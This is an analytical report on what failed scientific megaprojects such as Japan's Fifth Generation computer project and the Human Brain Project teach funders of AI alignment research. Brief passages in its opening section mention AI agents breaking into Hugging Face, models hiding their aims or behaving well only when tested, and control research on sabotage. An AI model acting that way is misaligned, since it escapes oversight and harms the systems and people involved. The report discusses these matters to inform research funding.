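# What failed scientific megaprojects can teach funders of AI safety research

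## Why funders of alignment research look to past megaprojects

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Philanthropists, governments and AI companies fund it, and their spending is rising fast, but they have no agreed way to tell whether the work is succeeding. Other funders have been in that position with very large research programmes. Since the 1970s, several such programmes have promised a breakthrough by a stated date and not delivered it, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, Europe's Human Brain Project, the fusion programmes and the American campaigns against cancer. They left long records of what their leaders promised, what they measured along the way and who objected, which funders of alignment research can now read knowing how things turned out.

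### What alignment researchers work on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, runs a grant fund called the Alignment Project. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the field as research into building and deploying AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Applicants must address one of two questions set out in the fund's *Our priority research areas*: how to stop an AI system from carrying out dangerous actions even when it tries to, or how to design systems that do not try.

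The projects AISI picked in its first round differ widely. LawZero, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's non-profit, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the rules under which AI systems operate, including what a system should remember and forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying the training procedure. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a training run will settle on, and their method makes the search follow a known probability distribution. A reviewer would struggle to rank these projects by progress, because they could learn almost nothing about the others from a good result in one.

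### Why a funder cannot easily tell whether it works

The AI systems that matter most may not exist yet. Suppose a grantee develops a training method that works on every model available today. AISI warns that such methods may not hold up as systems become more capable and autonomous, so this success would be only indirect evidence that the method will work on future systems. OpenAI similarly writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that "we do not yet know which approaches will prove most durable", and gives this as a reason to fund research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped working.

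Present systems supply some evidence. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company called in outside investigators, as Stan reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). Researchers can study such incidents and test ways to prevent them. But a method that stops today's agents might fail against a more capable system that hides its intentions better.

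Researchers also disagree about what a solution would look like. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the consultancy Arb Research's annual survey of the field, sets out the assumptions behind each line of work. The most common approach, which the survey calls iterative alignment, is to train a model, look at how it behaves and adjust it. Its supporters assume, among other things, that AI will improve smoothly, that a model cannot easily deceive people without practice, and that models learn concepts roughly like human ones. Researchers in AI control instead suppose that a system is already working against its overseers, and ask how to get useful work out of it while preventing sabotage.

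The two groups can disagree about whether the same result is progress. If a new training method halves the rate at which a model misbehaves, someone who thinks deception is hard for models will count that as a gain. A control researcher will reply that a model hiding its aims would produce the same numbers. The experiment can't settle this disagreement, so a funder has to take a side before judging whether the grant worked.

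### A field before its first paradigm

A field is *pre-paradigmatic* when its researchers do not yet agree on its main problems, methods or standards of success. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn described this condition in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in Kuhn's sense, is an achievement so convincing that researchers adopt it as the pattern for further work. They use it to decide which problems are worth attacking, which methods to use and what counts as a solution. Before a field has a paradigm, rival schools each start from their own foundations. Kuhn gave the example of the study of light before Newton, when several schools held different views of what light was and each relied on the observations that its own theory explained best.

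There is a good case for applying the word to alignment. Rival approaches rest on contradictory assumptions, and the Alignment Project deliberately spreads its money over mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, which is sensible when nobody knows where the answer will come from.

The case against the label starts with what most people in the field do. Arb Research estimates that the equivalent of more than 500 full-time staff work on iterative alignment, with most of the industry funding it. They share techniques, test them on similar models and publish results that others can reproduce, much as engineers do in a settled discipline. OpenAI argues that releasing systems gradually reveals problems early and provides evidence of what works in practice. Another objection is that a field can show progress without a theory. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for a century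 before anyone had a science of heat, and mine owners could still see the water level falling. The label can also do harm by giving researchers an excuse to stay confused and funders an excuse not to ask questions.

Both descriptions seem right, but for different parts of the field. People who adjust the behaviour of current models share methods and a rough standard. Work on systems more capable than their overseers has no such standard, and no equivalent of the falling water. Surveys probably make the field look more settled than it is. Arb Research, for example, admits that its review mostly captures work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. Much of the case for outside funding rests on future systems, so "pre-paradigmatic" fits the part of the field where a funder most needs guidance.

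### Who pays, and how much

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover technical safety, security and building the field, so the share for alignment itself is smaller. That share includes $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, which is Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far.

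The Alignment Project's entire fund is less than a quarter the size of the Resolution grant. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and by February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The project drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries, and AISI made 60 awards.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the best compilation of figures for the remaining philanthropies, though many of its numbers are best guesses and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. All figures in the table come from the bulletin except those for Coefficient Giving and the Alignment Project.

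| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250m | AI resilience, with model safety as one of four areas |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | AI safety, mostly by advising other donors |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems, AI welfare |
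| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Safety and governance capacity, mainly in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Mostly existential risk from AI |
| Alignment Project | over £15m at launch | £27m in all | Alignment research only |

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, could change this. In June 2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and planned to put a combined $25 billion into resilience and life sciences in the years ahead. Manifund noted that the foundation had not published a list of the resilience grants by 1 November.

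AI companies' spending on their own alignment work is harder to pin down, and headcount is the best guide available. Arb Research puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at each of five large companies, and less than 1% at one of them. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (Olson, 2026) estimates that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. By comparison, Anthropic alone has raised $141 billion and has commitments of roughly $800 billion for computing power, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also run fellowships for independent safety researchers, according to *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (Campus Technology, 2026).

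Funding for alignment research may grow. Stan reported that Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Anthropic has since done so. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that the existing big donors also hold much of their wealth in AI. If so, the budget for alignment research will rise and fall with the share prices of AI companies, regardless of what the research finds.

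### Megaprojects, proxies and Weinberg's worry

In this report, a *megaproject* is a research programme that costs hundreds of millions or more and follows a common plan towards a publicly stated goal. Its funders cannot wait until the end to find out whether it is working, so they rely on *progress indicators*, things they can observe during the programme and take as evidence that it is nearing its goal. Most indicators are *proxies*, measurable quantities used in place of the goal.

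A proxy used as a target tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure. This is *Goodhart's law*, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. Suppose a city wants its buses to get people where they are going. Because that is hard to measure, it counts the share of buses that leave each stop on time, which is a fair guide to the service at first. Then the city ties the bus company's payments to that figure, and drivers who are running late start to skip stops where people are waiting. Punctuality improves, but more passengers are left behind. Alignment adds another difficulty, because a model may learn to recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

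Funders also use proxies for their own performance. Coefficient Giving calls its rising totals a proxy for finding many opportunities it is excited about. That may well be true, but the totals would also rise if its standards had slipped.

In 1961, the physicist Alvin Weinberg, then director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked in *Science* whether particle colliders, crewed spaceflight and other very expensive projects were ruining science. Weinberg argued that big budgets bring a journalistic habit into research and reward the spectacular over the perceptive. In the essay's best-known line, quoted in Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong*, he wrote that one sees evidence of scientists "spending money instead of thought". A group that can afford twenty experiments may run them all before working out which one matters, a question it would have to answer first if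 it could afford only one.

Parts of alignment funding now look like the situation Weinberg described. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to think about how they could spend more, and it approved $10 million towards a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. It says that staff time limits it more than anything else, which suggests that the money is growing faster than the capacity to think about where it should go. But Coefficient expects AI to transform society, possibly within a few years, and on that view deciding slowly can also do harm. It also says that it puts impact ahead of giving money away and will keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

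Weinberg's worry may apply only to some kinds of problems. Scientific American observed that big budgets have worked for well-defined technical goals, such as building rockets or sequencing the genome, but doubted that they suit a goal as basic as a new understanding of the brain. If alignment is pre-paradigmatic, it is more like the problem of understanding the brain.

### Limits of the comparison

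The four programmes were chosen for this comparison because they disappointed, which is a poor way to choose cases. Suppose that all four announced a public deadline. If nearly all successful programmes did the same, a public deadline is not a warning sign. Comparing the four with two successes, the Human Genome Project and the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO, helps a little. If a success shares a feature with the failures, that feature does not always cause failure, but two successes are far too few to show how often it does harm. Hindsight makes the problem worse, because people remember the critics who were right and forget those who predicted disaster for projects that went well.

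People also dispute whether the four programmes failed. Each produced something of value, and its defenders judge it by that, while its critics judge it by what it originally promised. Even opponents of the Human Brain Project supported its work on data and software tools, according to Scientific American.

Alignment grants are also much smaller than megaprojects. The European Commission selected the Human Brain Project to receive about €1 billion over ten years, while the average award in the Alignment Project's first round is about £450,000. A small team with a two-year grant has little use for lessons about governing a consortium of a hundred institutions. Coefficient's yearly total is on the scale of a megaproject, but it goes to many separate organisations with no common plan. Resolution is the closest match among current grants, with $160 million and a single research direction, but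 it is still below the hundreds of millions in the definition.

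## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, 1982 to 1992

By the late 1970s Japanese computer makers had largely caught up with their foreign rivals, and the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) wanted a national project that would produce original science. A committee met more than a hundred times between 1979 and 1981 to choose one. It proposed a computer for what its members called knowledge information processing, which meant storing facts and rules about a subject and drawing conclusions from them. MITI presented the plan at an international conference in October 1981, and in 1982 it founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry it out. Koichi Furukawa, an ICOT deputy director, later wrote an account of these events, which David Kahaner (1993) condensed in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*.

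Kazuhiro Fuchi, ICOT's research director, started with about 40 engineers and computer scientists, all under 35, on loan for three years from the big computer companies. They had ten years, divided into three stages. ICOT spent about ¥8 billion on basic techniques from 1982 to 1984, about ¥22 billion on subsystems over the next four years, and about ¥21 billion on the complete prototype between 1989 and 1991. It spent a further ¥3.6 billion on an extra year of evaluation and improvement. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the total at ¥54.15 billion, or $416.54 million.

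### The bet on logic programming

ICOT wanted to combine knowledge processing with parallel hardware, in which many processors work on a problem at once. In the early 1980s, knowledge processing mostly meant expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Looking back in *言語をつくる* ("Making Languages", 2018), Kazunori Ueda, who designed the project's central language, showed a big gap between knowledge processing and parallel hardware and described logic programming as the working hypothesis for closing it.

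In logic programming, the programmer writes down statements that are true and leaves the computer to work out what follows from them. Alain Colmerauer in Marseille and Robert Kowalski in London invented the approach, and its best-known language is Prolog. This is a complete Prolog program:

```
needs_licence(X) :- drives(X).
drives(hana).
```

The first line means that X needs a licence if X drives, whoever X is, and the second means that Hana drives. Suppose a user asks whether Hana needs a licence. The question matches the left side of the first line, so the computer replaces it with the question of whether Hana drives. That matches the second line, so the answer is yes. Each match is one *logical inference*, so the answer took two. The user could also ask who needs a licence, and the computer would use the same two lines to find Hana's name.

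Neither line specifies how the computer should divide up its work. In a program with thousands of facts and many rules that might apply, one processor could follow one rule while another followed a different one, without the programmer having to arrange it. Specialists' knowledge also fits fairly naturally into rules of this kind. ICOT staked the whole project on the idea that a single language could therefore serve both the expert system and the parallel machine underneath it.

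Prolog itself proved a poor fit. When several rules might answer a question, Prolog tries one and goes back for the next if the first fails. Furukawa's team also found that the language had no basic way to describe simultaneous events. In December 1984 Ueda produced a replacement, Guarded Horn Clauses, in which each rule opens with a test called a guard. Once a rule passes its guard, the computer commits to that rule and drops the alternatives. ICOT based its main language, KL1, on this design, which Furukawa considered the project's most important achievement.

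David Warren, a logic programming researcher at the University of Bristol, admired KL1's elegance but thought ICOT had given up much of what made logic attractive. He wrote in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* that KL1 had no built-in way to search through alternative solutions and that programmers had to specify which parts of a program could run in parallel. Warren had a stake in the argument, because his group was building a rival system without these drawbacks. If he was right, though, ICOT kept the link between knowledge and hardware by making programmers do work that the machine was supposed to do.

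### What McCarthy predicted in 1983

The announcement caused alarm abroad. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that the Japanese would substantially succeed, and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised a similar effort. John McCarthy, the creator of Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used, reviewed the book for the magazine Reason. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) is useful evidence because he wrote it without hindsight, when ICOT was about a year old.

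McCarthy called building parallel machines for logic programming "a straightforward engineering task" and had little doubt that ICOT would do it. He was much less sure that computing would shift towards the intelligent processing of knowledge within ten years. He wrote that the level of intelligence ICOT was aiming for was "ill-defined", as were the applications. Some of the goals, such as giving a computer common sense, needed fundamental discoveries that nobody could schedule. When McCarthy visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He doubted that the problem suited people on three-year loans from computer companies.

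McCarthy also discussed how the United States should respond, and his argument is relevant to any large research plan. Some people wanted a programme like Apollo. McCarthy argued that Apollo worked because its managers began with a fairly precise plan that covered the whole project and did not depend on new scientific discoveries. They could push whatever was in the plan and ruthlessly cut everything else. When nobody can predict which research will matter, such cuts may remove work that the goal depends on. A single government plan also carries the risk that the group with the best political skills gets its ideas adopted. McCarthy pointed out that integrated circuits came from an approach that the US government had declined to support in 1960. He wanted money for unsolicited proposals, with researchers suggesting the goals and funders comparing the candidates.

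The same distinction applies to alignment research. A team can set a completion date for a testing platform, but not for understanding how people could oversee a system more capable than themselves.

McCarthy was not a neutral judge, since common sense was his own speciality and ICOT had passed over Lisp for Prolog. His "no-one" was also based on a single visit. ICOT's researchers later worked on non-monotonic reasoning, an important part of common sense in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. He expected the parallel machines to succeed and did not warn that ordinary computers might make them unnecessary. Even so, he was nearly right about what ICOT could and could not promise, based only on the published goals and a conversation.

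### A target in inferences per second

The planners chose logical inferences per second (LIPS) as their measure of performance. By the end of the project, ICOT was to have a prototype with about a thousand processors running at between 100 million and 1 billion LIPS. According to Warren, the best Prolog systems at the time of the announcement ran at 40,000 LIPS, so even the low end of the target required a 2,500-fold increase.

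ICOT met its speed target. Warren credited its Parallel Inference Machine (PIM) with more than 100 million logical inferences per second, called this "quite remarkable" and said that nobody should belittle it in hindsight. Sten-Åke Tärnlund of Uppsala University also put the figure at about 100 million in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*. Ueda gives 200 million for the PIM/m, one of the five PIM models ICOT built.

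Inference speed had an obvious weakness as a proxy, because a computer can draw conclusions very fast from very little knowledge. One of ICOT's showpiece applications, HELIC-II, took the facts of a criminal case and predicted the possible judgements. Parallel hardware made it faster, but to make it better the team needed lawyers to help describe more cases and legal rules. Shunichi Uchida, who managed ICOT's research department and generally saw the results in a favourable light, wrote in *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) that setting up this collaboration was harder than working with biologists had been, and that the ultimate goal of the research was "still very far away".

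What counted as an inference also changed during the project. The planners set their target with Prolog in mind, and ICOT reached it in KL1. Warren judged that KL1 inferences were "not quite as powerful", and Tärnlund noted that they might not be the original kind. Neither thought this spoiled the result, and a gap of more than a thousandfold is far too big for a change of units to explain. But a funder who watched only the total would not have known the unit had changed.

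The total also hid how fast each processor was. The first row of the table comes from Warren, the last two from Uchida, and the rest from Ueda. Uchida's team got KL1 running on ordinary workstations in 1993. KL0 was ICOT's earlier language, based on Prolog.

| Machine | Year | Language | Processors | Total LIPS | LIPS per processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Prolog systems | about 1981 | Prolog | 1 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
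| PSI-I (ICOT) | 1983 | KL0 | 1 | 35,000 | 35,000 |
| PSI-II (ICOT) | 1986 | KL0 | 1 | 330,000 | 330,000 |
| Multi-PSI (ICOT) | 1988 | KL1 | 64 | 5 million | 78,000 |
| PIM/m (ICOT) | 1992 | KL1 | 256 | 200 million | 780,000 |
| Sun SPARCstation 10 | 1993 | KL1 | 1 | 2 million | 2 million |
| DEC AXP | 1993 | KL1 | 1 | 3.7 million | 3.7 million |

The Multi-PSI consisted of 64 PSI-II processors, so the drop in speed per processor between 1986 and 1988 came from the new language and the need to coordinate the work. A LIPS figure therefore means little unless the language is known. The last three rows make a fairer comparison because they all use KL1. One processor in an ordinary Sun workstation was as fast as two to three in ICOT's special machine, and the DEC was as fast as nearly five. The evaluators' figure of 100 million LIPS would make the PIM/m only half as fast. Furukawa's forecasts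 imply an even lower speed, about 200,000 LIPS for each PIM processor board.

The comparison is a little unfair to ICOT, because the workstation figures come from a year later and a single processor never has to wait for messages from 255 others. The PIM/m was still much faster in total. Matching it would have taken about a hundred of the Suns, even if they lost no time communicating. But that lead came from the number of processors, and by then other manufacturers were also starting to sell parallel machines.

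The sequential machines, the PSI series, fared worse. ICOT had built hundreds of them for its own researchers. In *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, Keith Clark of Imperial College London (1992) wrote that they surely had no market, because the latest Prolog compilers ran at comparable speed on $5,000 workstations. Those workstations also ran all the standard Unix tools that people had come to depend on. Clark recalled that Lisp machines, computers designed specially for Lisp, had failed for the same reason. Warren agreed that advanced general-purpose processors now equalled or beat the PSI machines.

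Better compilers helped erode the advantage of specialised hardware. Peter Van Roy's doctoral thesis, *Can Logic Programming Execute as Fast as Imperative Programming?*, describes a Prolog compiler about five times faster than a leading commercial system, without special hardware. By 1995, Van Roy was writing that the design of Prolog hardware had died down since 1990 because compilers and standard machines had improved rapidly. Commercial chips keep improving during the years it takes to build a specialised machine. The planning committee had set the target as a fixed range of speeds before ICOT existed, so ICOT could reach it on schedule and still lose its advantage over ordinary machines.

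### Why funding by stages did not help

MITI funded the project in stages rather than committing ten years of money at the start. According to ICOT's *R&D History of the FGCS Project*, ICOT drew up the detailed plan for each stage at the end of the one before, and the budget was to depend on what the researchers had achieved. Funders now use the term *stage gates* for planned reviews at which funding continues, changes or stops according to results. Average spending rose from about ¥2.7 billion a year in the first stage to ¥5.5 billion in the second and ¥7 billion in the third, and a re-examination halfway through the third stage added a year to the project.

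A likely reason is that ICOT always had a faster machine to show. The PSI-II ran about nine times as fast as the PSI-I, and the PIM/m 40 times as fast as the Multi-PSI. Anyone comparing each new machine with the last would have seen steady success. The reviews needed an *outside comparison*, in which people who do not benefit from the result test the product against the best rival method. In June 1992, at the end of the ten years, the evaluators were still asking for one. Warren told ICOT that it had to show that programs ran better than they would under other approaches, for a similar amount of programming effort, and not only that they ran faster as processors were added. Clark wanted to see KL1 running on a standard multiprocessor.

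Warren partly blamed the schedule. He argued that nobody can plan ten years of basic research in advance, and that ICOT's fixed phases, milestones and hardware deliverables seemed to have ruled out the changes of direction that research needs. That may be too strong, since ICOT replaced its central language within three years of starting. But it kept designing its own hardware to the end, and Warren thought that hardware and operating systems had taken effort that ICOT could have put into knowledge processing, the project's original purpose. Clark, who otherwise praised the work warmly, asked whether ICOT had needed to build five versions of the parallel machine.

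### The evaluators and their friends

On 3 June 1992, during an international conference in Tokyo on the project's results, ICOT held a closed workshop to evaluate the project. According to ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the organisers wanted to hear from leading foreign scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project". Uchida and Fuchi write in their *Preface* to the proceedings that they asked for presentations from people who had done joint research with ICOT. Fuchi chaired the workshop. Ten visitors spoke for ten minutes each, and officials from MITI later presented their plans for the software.

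Some of the ties were personal. In *Some Thoughts on the FGCS Project*, a researcher from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States thanked several ICOT staff by name for their friendship and hospitality, and hoped to continue the relationships. The audience included at least one outsider, Alain Michard of the French institute INRIA, who wrote in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) that he had never dealt directly with ICOT before. But because the subject was outside his field, he concentrated on how people might use the results and left the science mostly to others.

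Ehud Shapiro (1992), of the Weizmann Institute in Israel, compared the workshop to a well-orchestrated campaign of psychological warfare against the two MITI officials in the room. One after another, members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT going. As far as he knew, they had not coordinated, and he acknowledged that they might simply be right. Shapiro was a member of this group himself, and his language Concurrent Prolog had been a model for KL1. He too asked for ICOT to continue.

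Shapiro had hoped that ten years would prove the superiority of logic programming "beyond doubt" and put commercial applications well on their way. Neither had happened. ICOT's applications showed that the approach was practical but not that it was better than the alternatives. He blamed this partly on lack of time, since the hardware and software had to come first, and more on the "artificial setup" in which ICOT had developed the applications. He argued that people who need an application should build it themselves, where they need it. He proposed that ICOT move its software to standard machines and pay outside groups to try it. He expected fifty grants of ¥10 million a year, ¥500 million in total, to return far more than the same money spent on a team inside ICOT.

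The evaluators were close to ICOT, but they still saw what was wrong. Clark, Warren and Shapiro all wrote serious criticisms, and they understood the technology well enough to be precise. Their closeness to ICOT may have had more effect on what they recommended. Clark and Warren also wanted the work to continue in a smaller institute, and few of the speakers had any reason to suggest that MITI spend the money on something else.

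MITI's own committee saw academic value in the results but concluded, as Uchida reports, that they were too far from what the market needed for companies to commercialise them within a few years. The annual budget fell from ¥7.2 billion in 1991 to ¥1.3 billion in 1993, and the number of people working on the project at outside companies fell from 500 to 50. A two-year follow-on project moved the software to ordinary Unix computers, as the critics had asked, and ICOT's research centre closed in March 1995.

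### Did it fail?

The New York Times reported on 5 June 1992 that the project was "fizzling to a close", in a story that Thayer Watkins reproduces in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. According to the story, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The newspaper also reported that ICOT's approach had seemed wise in 1982, but that by 1992 the industry was going another way.

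Several scholars reply that the paper applied the wrong test. Yoshiaki Nakamura and Minoru Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that the project was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. They say the government was funding basic research to benefit the international community, and they judge the project a success by that measure. Colin Garvey, in *Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Fifth Generation*, likewise holds that the project planned no commercial technologies. In his view, American computer experts portrayed it as an economic threat and other governments believed them. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research consortia as a vehicle for basic research*, also treat the project as basic research and most value the way its knowledge spread to others. However, they doubt that its design can serve as a model for future projects. Nakamura and Shibuya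 worked on both Japanese papers, so the two are not independent.

Evidence from the time supports the defenders. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that ICOT didn't think about spin-offs, and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits didn't need a national project, because individual companies could provide them. According to Furukawa's history, MITI was also moving away from industrial catching-up before the project began. The defenders seem to be right on the narrow point that ICOT didn't promise products by 1992.

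Their argument deals less well with McCarthy's half of the problem. The stated aim was a new technology for knowledge information processing, which Shapiro understood in 1982 to mean systems suited to "the major computer applications of the next decade". By 1992 ICOT had a fast machine, a good language and a set of demonstrations. Defenders can call the project a success if they judge it by the engineering plan and set aside the larger hope, as Tärnlund openly said he would. Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, thought that the public had mistaken a vision for a target. Replacing the original goal with an easier one and judging success by that is called *goal substitution*. This is only a partial case of it, because the speed target was in the plan from the start. But speed was the only part of the plan with a numerical target, and it became the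 main evidence that the whole plan had worked.

Bibel preferred to ask how the world would have differed without the project. He wrote that, judged by economic impact alone, it would have to be called "a total failure", because that impact was probably close to zero so far. But he thought this a senseless way to judge basic research after ten years, and he counted other effects. Fear of Japan had helped to start large computing programmes in the United States and Europe. *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) describes the resulting contest as lasting more than a decade. Bibel regarded those programmes as a success for Japan, though Japanese taxpayers might have disagreed.

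The project's effect on people is easier to credit. ICOT brought together engineers from competing companies, gave them e-mail and contact with foreign researchers, and expected them to publish, all of which was unusual in Japanese corporate research at the time. Evan Tick, who had worked alongside these engineers, judged in *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992) that the project had produced a generation of technical managers well grounded in advanced computer science. Bibel estimated that hundreds of young researchers learned from it. About 30 people from ICOT and its partner companies moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993.

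The project's programming languages outlasted its machines. Guarded Horn Clauses and its relatives led to concurrent constraint programming, a general theory of how processes communicate by adding to and checking shared information. Ueda traces several later languages for high-performance computing to the same ideas. Ian Foster of Argonne, who helped design the parallel language Swift, wrote to Ueda that Swift was concurrent logic programming "in another guise". ICOT's theorem prover, a program that searches for mathematical proofs, settled some open problems in algebra. ICOT also gave away its software, and people in 45 countries had copied 12,000 files by late 1994, although many of the early programs needed a PIM to run.

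Ueda himself distrusts any single verdict on the project. A large project has academic, economic, social and human results, and he jokes that adding them up is a type error, a programmer's term for combining incompatible kinds of things. He also considers it almost impossible to compare a real project with what might have happened without it, as Bibel wanted to do. The younger computer scientist who invited Ueda to lecture in 2018 was born in 1981 and grew up believing that the project was a huge failure. After hearing an earlier talk by Ueda and checking it against his own expertise, he decided that "failure" was too simple a description.

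## The Human Brain Project, 2013 to 2023

In a 2009 TED talk, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said he would simulate the whole human brain on a supercomputer, with its 86 billion neurons and the 100 trillion synapses that connect them. "We can do it within 10 years," he said. He suggested that the simulation might be conscious, and elsewhere that it would help discover drugs, replace some animal experiments and lead to robots with cognitive skills. In January 2013 the European Commission chose his proposal, the Human Brain Project, for about €1 billion of funding over ten years. When the project closed in September 2023, it had produced brain maps, software and thousands of papers, but had not simulated a whole human brain.

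### Why the Commission chose it

Markram was a respected experimenter at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne. Since 2005 he had also led the Blue Brain Project, which used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small piece of rat brain. Many neuroscientists doubted that he could simulate a human brain within a decade. But according to Stefan Theil's history of the project in Scientific American, the Commission seems to have looked more closely at the project's economic and political benefits than at whether the science was feasible. It had set up a competition for billion-euro "flagship" projects because it feared that Europe was falling further behind the United States in computing.

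A jury of 25 picked two winners from six finalists. The Commission never published the jurors' names, saying it wanted to protect them from repercussions. At least one was a neuroscientist, and the others came from different fields. Outsiders can guard against specialists who favour their friends, but a jury with so little expertise in neuroscience had no good way to judge whether a bold plan was possible.

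The competition also rewarded exaggeration. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after the crisis of 2014, described meetings where someone would ask for a more exciting draft. The applicants would promise more, and soon even the scientists were repeating the promises. Ebell had a reason to blame his predecessors, but people outside the project had the same impression. The Cambridge neuroscientist Timothy O'Leary told Nature he doubted that the project would have won the money without a "ridiculously ambitious goal" (reprinted in Scientific American as *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*).

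One selection criterion was the size of the participating scientific community, and the proposal started with more than 240 laboratories. That number was weaker evidence of scientific support than it seemed. In *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, Frégnac and Laurent (2014) explained that many neuroscientists, including themselves, had joined without believing all the promises, because such an opportunity seemed unlikely to come again. A funder of alignment research could make the same mistake by counting the groups that sign up to an agenda, since a big enough budget will attract groups that doubt the agenda.

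### How to simulate a brain cell by cell

Blue Brain built its models from the bottom up. Its researchers defined the volume of a brain region and filled it with neurons of the right types at the right densities. They gave each neuron a branching shape and electrical properties based on laboratory measurements, and then connected the branches with synapses. To run the model, a computer divides every neuron into short segments and keeps track of the voltage in each. In a standard version, the voltage *V* changes according to this equation:

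```
C dV/dt = g1(E1 - V) + g2(E2 - V) + ... + I
```

*C* is the segment's capacity to store charge. Each *g* measures how far one type of channel in the cell's membrane is open, and the matching *E* is the voltage towards which that channel pulls the segment. *I* is the current that arrives from neighbouring segments and from synapses. The computer updates every segment and repeats this for each fraction of a millisecond. When a neuron fires, the signal travels to its synapses and changes the currents in other cells.

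By 2011 Blue Brain had built a circuit of about a million cells. A human brain has 86,000 times as many. Critics mainly objected that even a perfect copy of the brain's circuits might behave like a brain without showing anyone how memory or emotion works. They argued that someone could likewise copy a computer's hardware atom by atom and still learn little about the software running on it.

Markram's side replied, reasonably, that researchers can do things to a simulation that they can't do to a living brain, such as silencing any cell and recording all the others. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), written by five experts for the Commission, adds that the original plan was to check the models against biological experiments. Any mismatch would show where data were missing.

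Simulating a brain works only if the modellers have enough data and a definite idea to test. Frégnac and Laurent argued that they had neither. Nobody had a detailed map of the connections between human neurons, and there were "no formulated biological hypotheses for these simulations to test". If a model with millions of estimated values gives wrong results, its builders can't easily tell which values are to blame. If the results are right, the builders may have just adjusted the values until they got them.

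In *Brain in the Shell*, the philosophers Haueis and Slaby found a related problem in the project's planning documents. The planners assumed that earlier research had already produced most of the necessary data, so they concentrated on models and collected few new measurements. Haueis and Slaby pointed out that the project could then present the lack of laboratory comparisons as an advantage, by arguing that computer experiments escape the limits of laboratory ones. This argument makes a programme very hard to test.

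Markram called his approach a paradigm shift and accused critics of being unwilling to accept it. But he did not yet have the kind of convincing achievement that Kuhn meant by a paradigm. When the Commission chose the project, Blue Brain had been running for more than seven years without publishing a comprehensive, peer-reviewed account of its findings.

### The revolt of 2014

The Human Brain Project started work in October 2013, with EPFL as coordinator and Markram as one of three executive directors. By spring 2014, the three had drafted a plan for the second phase that dropped cognitive neuroscience, the study of how the brain produces abilities such as memory and decision-making. The project then lost the people best placed to judge whether a simulation explained anything about thought, when the 18 laboratory leaders in cognitive neuroscience resigned, including the director of that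 part of the project.

On 7 July 2014, more than 150 scientists published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*. The signatories included Peter Dayan of University College London, Zachary Mainen of the Champalimaud Centre in Lisbon, and May-Britt and Edvard Moser, who won a Nobel Prize three months later. They wrote that the project was "not on course" and asked for a transparent review of its science and management. If the Commission could not guarantee such a review, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers instead. The message had more than 750 signatures by September and later more than 800.

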